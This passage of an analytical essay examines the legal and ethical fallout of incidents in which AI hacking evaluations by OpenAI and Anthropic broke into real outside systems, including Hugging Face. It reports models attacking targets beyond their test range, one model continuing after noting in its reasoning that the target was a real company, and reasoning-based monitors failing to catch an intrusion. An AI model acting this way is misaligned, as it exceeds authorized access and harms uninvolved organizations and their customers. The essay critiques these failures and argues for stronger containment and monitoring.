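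California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its testing, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small amount for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the judge counted every customer OpenAI allegedly misled. The order to change its testing could matter more than a penalty of either size.

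### When software chooses the target

The states may also have preferred consumer law because intent is hard to prove here. The CFAA requires intentional access, which was easy to show against Morris. OpenAI's staff also told software to break into machines, but they meant it to attack a test range and tried to keep it there. OpenAI says no employee chose Hugging Face as a target, so it could argue that the access was accidental.

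A prosecutor could reply that the company restarted its tests two days after finding that an intruder had taken over an internal system. Restarting them looks more like recklessness than intent, and even the CFAA's offense of reckless damage requires intentional access. The case would be much stronger if someone at OpenAI had known that the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue.

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company and then kept attacking. If a human contractor had done the same, prosecutors would treat the note as strong evidence of intent. But a model can't be a defendant, and Anthropic's staff didn't know what it had written because they hadn't read the transcript at the time. Courts shouldn't excuse that ignorance too readily, or companies would have a reason not to read their own logs.

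Under consumer law, a court can largely avoid deciding who picked the target. It can ask what OpenAI promised about its safeguards and whether the promise was true. The nuisance claim concerns whether the company's testing endangers the public. Neither is quite the question Hugging Face would ask, because it suffered a break-in, and the damage was the same whether or not OpenAI had misled its own customers beforehand.

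### The same four questions for a company and a student

A student might download an AI model, build a practice network at home and tell the model that everything on the network is simulated. If the student forgets to disconnect the internet, the model could break into a security company overnight. Anthropic's models did much the same thing, so it's fair to judge Anthropic and the student by the same criteria.

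Neither had authorization. Both could permit an attack on the practice network, but nobody had asked the security company for its permission. The men who broke into the Iowa courthouse at least carried a letter that covered the building. Thanks or forgiveness afterwards wouldn't make up for the missing authorization, just as Uber's payment didn't. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration, but Delangue couldn't forgive OpenAI on behalf of the customers whose datasets the agents had accessed.

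The purpose was genuine in both cases, and nobody wanted the outsiders' data. But good faith also requires designing a test to avoid harm, and both the student and Anthropic told a model that it had no internet access without making sure. OpenAI had tried harder to isolate its test, but it also had more warning that its agents were getting into places they shouldn't. Before restarting, it fixed the specific weaknesses it had found, but it could have kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing.

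The intrusions were also disproportionate, because a developer can measure how well a model hacks by having it attack a mock system. OpenAI pointed out that the incident showed such abilities work against real systems. That is useful to know, but Microsoft also learned something useful from the attack on Tay, so a useful lesson isn't enough to make an attack a legitimate test.

Timing is the strongest point in the companies' favor. Researchers had published a paper on ExploitGym in May, and Anthropic had been running hacking tests since February 2025, so neither company invented the tests as an excuse. But that earlier purpose covers only the attacks on the test range. Anthropic explained the intrusions afterwards, and its explanation turned out to be too favorable to its models. It then investigated further and published a less flattering account, which is good evidence that it wasn't just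 making excuses.

The student and the companies therefore ran legitimate tests that led to illegitimate intrusions. If anything, the companies deserve stricter treatment than the student, because they had security teams, paid partners and much more powerful models.

### Were the tests worth the risk?

Developers argue that they have to run these tests before release. Otherwise they would learn how well a model hacks only when a customer used it against somebody. Testing with every safeguard on would mostly measure the safeguards, and a criminal might find a way around those. The companies also say they were open about what went wrong. This counts strongly in Anthropic's favor, because the organizations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions and might never have found out. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and had found the address of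 an OpenAI system in its evidence.

Critics reply that reasonable controls would have prevented the harm, and the companies concede much of this. Anthropic said that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI said that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

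The critics have the better argument about controls. Testers need to remove a model's refusals to measure its skill, but they can still monitor it. A monitor that halts the run when the model contacts an outside system wouldn't lower the model's score on the permitted task. Such monitors have to check the model's actions as well as its writing. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that blocked actions live reliably caught this kind of behavior. Others, which reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

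The critics' case for stopping the tests is weaker. A pause until somebody has verified the containment would do little harm compared with another breach like the one at Hugging Face, but a permanent ban would leave developers guessing which safeguards a new model needs. Regulators should also be careful about punishing disclosure. Fewer companies will search their records if those that publish what they find are sued and those that never look are not. A state could reduce penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly and increase them for companies that hide them.

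### What a developer owes the people outside the test

A developer's safe harbor doesn't bind outsiders, so the developer needs other ways to protect them. Before the test, it should have someone who didn't build the range try to reach the internet from inside it. It should also give the model a written list of permitted targets and an easy way to abort the task. According to Anthropic, the version of Opus 4.6 in the January incident broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

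A developer that hires a partner to build the test environment is still responsible for the test. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. If a model breaks into outsiders' systems during a test, the developer should tell the victims what it took and changed, help remove anything it left behind, and pay for the cleanup.

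Developers should also check their own tests whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified AI. When Hugging Face published its notice on July 16, OpenAI asked whether its data was safe, and four days later it linked its own agents to the attack. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look.
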